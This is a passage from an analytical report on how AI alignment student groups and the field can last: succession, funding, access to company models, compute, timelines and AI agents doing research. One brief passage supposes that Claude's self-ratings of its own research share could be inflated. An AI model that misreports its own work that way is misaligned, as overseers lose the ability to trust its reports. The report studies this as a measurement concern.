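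A mentor can warn an organiser about succession long before it feels urgent. But Topaz asks mentors for only about a year's experience of running a group, so some may never have handed one over. Kairos could improve on this by recruiting mentors whose own groups survived after they left. The Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, may lend organisers to promising new groups for their first term. That helps a busy founder, but it could hide that a group has too few organisers of its own until the helpers leave.

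The handover calculation assumes that groups fail independently, so it leaves out the risk of relying on one supporter. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and if that money stopped, many groups would lose their funding and mentors in the same term. Clubs that need only a room and a few volunteers would get through this more easily than clubs that depend on free dinners.

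Groups run by graduate students change hands less often, since a doctorate often takes five years or more. Pathfinder offers some graduate organisers a stipend. Graduate students also know more about the subject. At UBC, a doctoral student named Justice taught the ARENA exercises to a class, and few people dropped out. Justice found this less work than an ordinary teaching job but thought that alignment researchers should generally do research instead. Relying on graduate students to run a group takes up the time of the people closest to doing alignment research.

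Professors can stay for decades, though one who only signs a club's registration form would add very little. They are also hard to recruit. Lucy and Josh approached several and got little response. Georgia Tech's organisers met about eight new professors in 2025–26 and gained new research projects and a free meeting room. At least six of the professors promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing approved the idea. The promises are only verbal, but a centre would remain after the students who proposed it graduate, and it could provide the supervisors that the group's members lack.

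The evidence for paid staff is mixed. Harsini and Smith admire Cru, an evangelical Christian organisation with more than 1,700 chapters, which employs people to work on particular campuses. They also admire the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation whose chapters at over 200 law schools rely on unpaid students, even though those chapters change leaders constantly because an American law degree takes only three years. Both organisations have a strong central body and a large supply of sympathetic people. Alignment groups at most universities can count only on a strong central body.

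CEA used to pay organisers of new effective altruism groups. In the autumn of 2022, 104 of the 112 organisers in its programme received a stipend, and they rated the stipends among the programme's most valuable parts. CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends in late 2023 because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere. Organisers will say they value being paid, so comparing the survival rates of groups started before and after the change would be more informative than their ratings.

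Kairos plans to fund regional organisers who each serve several groups. Suppose an organiser costs $125,000 a year, the middle of the basic salary range that Kairos advertises for generalist staff, and looks after ten groups. If this cuts the annual lapse rate from 20 to 10 percent, it saves one group a year for $125,000. If the rate instead falls from 10 to 5 percent, each group saved costs $250,000. The organiser would also improve the groups that were never going to close, so the true cost of saving one is lower. But without knowing the current lapse rate, Kairos can't tell which estimate is closer.

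### Groups that end early

A group that closes after two years may still have done a lot of good. If UBC's group had ended when its founders graduated, about seven of its former participants would still be working in AI safety. Even if only two of them owed their careers to the group, it would have achieved a lot for a year of volunteers' evenings and some cheap dinners, and more than a club that meets for ten years without helping anyone into the field.

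Members who go on to research jobs can also continue a group's work elsewhere. In the example based on Feynman diagrams, the idea barely spread when adopters passed it on for only two years. A student who organises for two years and then becomes a researcher may mentor newcomers for decades, so the length of that career matters more than how long the club lasts. Funders who want more alignment researchers should therefore keep track of former members, including those of groups that have closed.

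A group's early end is a real loss for its university. If everyone the group helps leaves for Berkeley or London, the next interested student has nobody to talk to. Starting again can be quick, as it may prove to be at Penn, but Penn's founders were encouraged by an outside initiative, and the university still went well over a year without a group. Organisers who can't find a successor could at least pass the accounts, the mailing list and a few pages of advice to a sympathetic professor or a national supporter, so that the next founders have a list of people who have already shown interest.

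## Where alignment differs from the historical cases

A research group that wants to examine the strongest AI systems needs permission from the companies that own them, although a student club can restart with a room and an old mailing list. Phage researchers and radio astronomers did not need a company's permission to study their subjects. They also had decades to build their fields, while alignment researchers may have much less time. People did all the research in those earlier fields, but AI systems already do some of the work in alignment.

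### Telescopes and company models

By the 1960s radio astronomers also depended on equipment that few universities could afford, so they shared it. Parkes in Australia and the American national observatory let outsiders compete for observing time. The American policy of judging proposals on merit, wherever they came from, became known as "open skies". Successful applicants could publish whatever they found.

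Radio astronomy's instruments were scarce, but anyone with an aerial could observe the sky, which is how researchers in Sydney caught the errors in the Cambridge survey. Alignment researchers study the model itself, and if its owner refuses access, nobody outside the company can check a finding about it.

Even outsiders invited into an AI company cannot report everything they see. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other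 AI developers. That reason is understandable for a company, but an observatory would rarely have a similar reason to withhold evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

Universities can still do a great deal without company access. They can download open models, examine their internals, retrain them, plant faults in them and test methods of oversight. Open models are fairly capable. In *Import AI 461*, Clark describes a benchmark of 82 tasks that a research intern might do, such as spotting invented data in a manuscript. The best system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68.3 percent, and a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, scored about 60 percent. But universities can't study a company's training runs, its unreleased models or the behaviour of agents inside its own systems.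 If a new kind of failure appears first in the strongest models, company staff will see it first, and perhaps no one else will for some time.

Computing power is a separate problem. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $552,000 over a year of 230 working days. Each one-year grant CIFAR gave Canadian alignment researchers would pay for less than four months of such use, with nothing left for a student.

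### What Nvidia's pledge can buy

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain, or $50 million a year for five years. Researchers will use it partly to test AI agents and find ways to reduce their risks, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the recipients as leading academic laboratories and notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The beneficiaries include Imperial College London and a laboratory it founded with Oxford and University College London. A week after the pledge, Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments involved, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates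 $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) in the college's student newspaper.

At the median OpenAI researcher's rate, $50 million a year would supply about 90 people. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia is giving time on chips while OpenAI's figure is a list price for using its models. Still, 90 is large compared with the 131 people McAleese counted in university safety groups worldwide. The pledge runs for five years, which is long enough for a doctorate.

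However, computing power does not provide a supervisor or access to the inside of a closed model. A university can use Nvidia's chips to run an open model but not to look inside GPT-6.2. OpenAI is offering 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models, but although they can put questions to the models, they can't examine their internals or training. The terms of a gift can also steer research. American military money drew early radio astronomers towards wavelengths of a few centimetres. Similarly, Nvidia's gift is for work on agents, so a group that wants to study something else may find computing power harder to get.

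### Researchers who leave for companies

Companies also compete with universities for people. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after universities lost AI professors to companies, students from those universities created fewer AI start-ups. This suggests that students lose something when a professor leaves, although the study looked at start-ups rather than research groups.

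Both studies cover AI in general. McAleese counted 90 technical safety researchers at companies that build large models, fewer than at universities. There seems to be no published count of how many alignment professors have left for companies, or of how many company researchers would otherwise have become professors.

Company hiring, like emigration, takes potential successors away from universities. But people who join a company can still train newcomers, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has done through MATS, so company hiring harms apprenticeship less than it harms university succession. A permanent post is also less valuable when companies control the most important systems. It still protects a professor's salary and students, but it no longer guarantees the means to study those systems. Company posts are insecure too, since a company can dissolve a team within days.

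### Two decades or a few years

Delbrück began working on phage in 1938, and molecular biology's first institutes in Europe date from around 1960. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a 2025 essay, argues that student groups should not count on having that long. It argues that once AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that people now do remotely, AI systems would do the alignment research if people still controlled them, and human researchers would be largely obsolete. On this view, recruiting people who can't contribute before then would achieve little.

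The essay relies on two forecasters. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk, gave a median estimate of 13 years until the threshold, but later found that progress on some long tasks was almost twice as fast as expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, gave a 50% chance of reaching it between 2025 and 2027. On this view, groups should run small, selective programmes instead of large events, and concentrate on graduate students, professors and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years. Technically skilled students who would need longer could work on AI policy, where there is less to learn first.

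Suppose a year of organising can win over either one graduate student, who starts useful research in one year, or two undergraduates, who start in four. If the threshold is three years away, the graduate student contributes two years of research before it and the undergraduates contribute none. If it is seven years away, both options yield six years of research. If it is ten years away, the undergraduates contribute twelve years in total and the graduate student nine.

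The answer depends heavily on those four years. A reader of the essay objected that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates may be the better choice even over two years. If both undergraduates needed only nine months, the upper end of Kairos's estimate for its most promising participants, they would be ahead for any threshold more than a year away. Most undergraduates would not be among those participants, so a group would do better to select for ability and free time than for degree level.

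The forecasts also leave more time for slow research than the essay's advice suggests. Kokotajlo's gave a 38 percent chance that the threshold would be reached in 2025 or 2026, which have now almost passed. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six leading models on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Removing 2025 and 2026 from the forecast and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives a 55 percent chance that the threshold comes after 2030, about when someone who starts a doctorate now would finish. Kokotajlo might well give different odds after a year of fast progress. But anyone who accepts even roughly these odds should want some students to start doctorates.

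The essay recommends keeping groups alive. Able students arrive every year, the forecasts may be wrong, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. A group may also be needed later to support distressed students or to campaign. Writing down passwords and giving a successor more responsibility take little time away from research, so a group can take these precautions even if its leaders think they will probably never be needed. The essay adds that many of the most valuable careers to come out of these groups have been the organisers' own. If so, handing over the leadership also gives another student the experience of organising.

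Professors are worth recruiting whether timelines are short or long, because one who turns to alignment can contribute soon and, if AI takes longer, can supervise students for decades. The older specialties also grew fastest when they recruited people who were already trained. Radio astronomers were making discoveries within a year of the war's end because they had learned their methods on radar, and the phage course took people with doctorates. Recruiting trained people still makes sense if timelines are short, as do short courses and apprenticeships. Short timelines do more to weaken the case for new departments, degrees and long lines of academic descendants, which take decades to produce results.

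Some people who expect superintelligence soon are building new institutions anyway. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus have founded Sequent, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Sequent wants 40 to 80 staff within a couple of years and hopes to raise $100–150 million at first. Much of its planned work is theoretical and depends less on access to company models. But Sequent first brought together people who already worked on alignment, so its founding did not enlarge the field.

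### When AI does part of the research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff hand to them. In October, without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

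The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so the figure may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Anthropic measured something closer to a share of all the work. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time a person would need and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Errors in those ratings could change the 26 percent figure considerably, but they could hardly explain the whole rise unless Claude had become much more generous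 in its ratings.

Agents can already replace some of the help that newcomers used to get from colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. The laser builders of 1971 had to visit or telephone a working laboratory to reproduce published work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that several of the company's teams held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. A group in a city with no experienced alignment researcher stands to gain the most from agents' help, because it had nobody to ask before.

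People who came to a help session for one answer may also have met a future collaborator or heard about an unpublished result. If AI agents answer the routine questions, newcomers could lose these less obvious benefits. They will need other occasions to meet, so local groups and workshops may matter more.

Whether small groups can do more depends on what limits them. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents could do 60 of them. If their work needed no checking, the researcher would spend 40 hours and could finish two and a half times as many projects. If checking took 20 hours, the researcher could finish only about 1.7 times as many. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required more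 expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI. The scientists had signed up for its academic plan, so people who distrust AI are probably missing from the sample.

Checking may be a bigger burden in alignment than in mathematics, because a computer can verify a formal proof but no program can certify that an experiment measured deception. Even in mathematics, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its manuscripts the day after releasing them. Alignment researchers also have a problem that phage researchers did not, because the agent doing the work may be closely related to the model under study and may share the fault they are trying to find. If groups everywhere rely on the same two or three models, they could all miss the same things, as can groups whose founders come from one circle of friends.

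### Are trainees still needed?

Trainees usually contribute by doing well-defined tasks, which is also the work that agents do best. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". In its November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the answer does not show which colleagues they would have given up. But it suggests that a manager with a fixed budget might hire fewer beginners.

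At a university, a doctoral student costs far less than the $552,000 a year that the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost at list prices, so few professors could replace students with agents on that scale. This could change quickly if agent prices fall.

People with more expertise also get more out of the agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding-agent sessions with Claude from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Someone therefore still has to learn the subject, but beginners used to learn it partly by doing the routine work that agents now do. Groups may need to give trainees such work for practice even when an agent could do it faster.

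Judgement may not remain a human speciality either. In an internal test, Anthropic had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions and compared its choices with a human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The intern benchmark that Clark describes includes a task in which an agent must recognise, after five failed rounds of adjustments, that it should give up. Knowing when to abandon a project seemed a good example of what people learn only from a mentor. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement in November, though one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

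For now, AI agents let trained people do more and make untrained people less useful to an employer. As a result, a group's output is a weaker sign that its work will continue. In the past, a laboratory that wanted to publish more usually had to take on more students, some of whom became its successors. A professor with good agents could publish more each year while training nobody, and the work would stop when that professor left. Invariant theory lost its specialists in roughly this way, though AI played no part. If AI soon does nearly all alignment research, a lack of human successors may not reduce output, but people will still have to decide whether to trust the results.

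### The specialties that disappeared

Historians wrote about molecular biology and radio astronomy because those fields succeeded. A few failures are also on record, such as Delbrück's *Phycomyces* workshops, but most of these are known because of their connection with someone famous. Mullins's reliance on the phage group is one example of this bias, which affects nearly every case in the comparison.

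We can't tell from successes alone whether an energetic organiser helps a specialty get started. Suppose 200 groups of researchers tried to start one and 20 succeeded, 16 of them with such an organiser. If 144 of the 180 failures also had an organiser, the chance of success was 10 percent with or without one. If only 36 of the failures did, the chance was 31 percent with an organiser and 3 percent without.

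Some specialties also fail because the thing they study doesn't exist. In the late 1960s, chemists in several countries investigated polywater, a supposedly new and much thicker form of water. The eminent Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin championed it, and the research spread easily between laboratories, which published hundreds of papers on it. The field collapsed in the early 1970s, when researchers concluded that impurities explained the results.

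A fair sample would therefore have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Historians could use all the applications a foundation received for new lines of research in a given decade, including those it refused, or the session titles at scientific congresses. They would need a minimum standard for what counts as an attempt, such as three researchers at two institutions who used a common name for their work. They would also need to record each group's leader, money, training and host at an early date, because people remember the founders of successful fields as more inspiring than they may have seemed at the time.

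The study also needs to define success. It could count a specialty as successful if, after 25 years, several universities have staff who supervise doctorates in it. Genetic toxicology might fail that test despite its place in drug approval, so the study should treat absorption into other fields as a separate outcome. It should also record whether the original problem turned out to be real and whether anyone solved it.

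Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten cases of the outcome for each factor studied. Six factors would require 60 successes, or 600 attempts if one in ten succeeds. Failed specialties also leave fewer archives. A study of alignment would be much easier if researchers started now, recording every existing group and research direction while nobody knows which will last.
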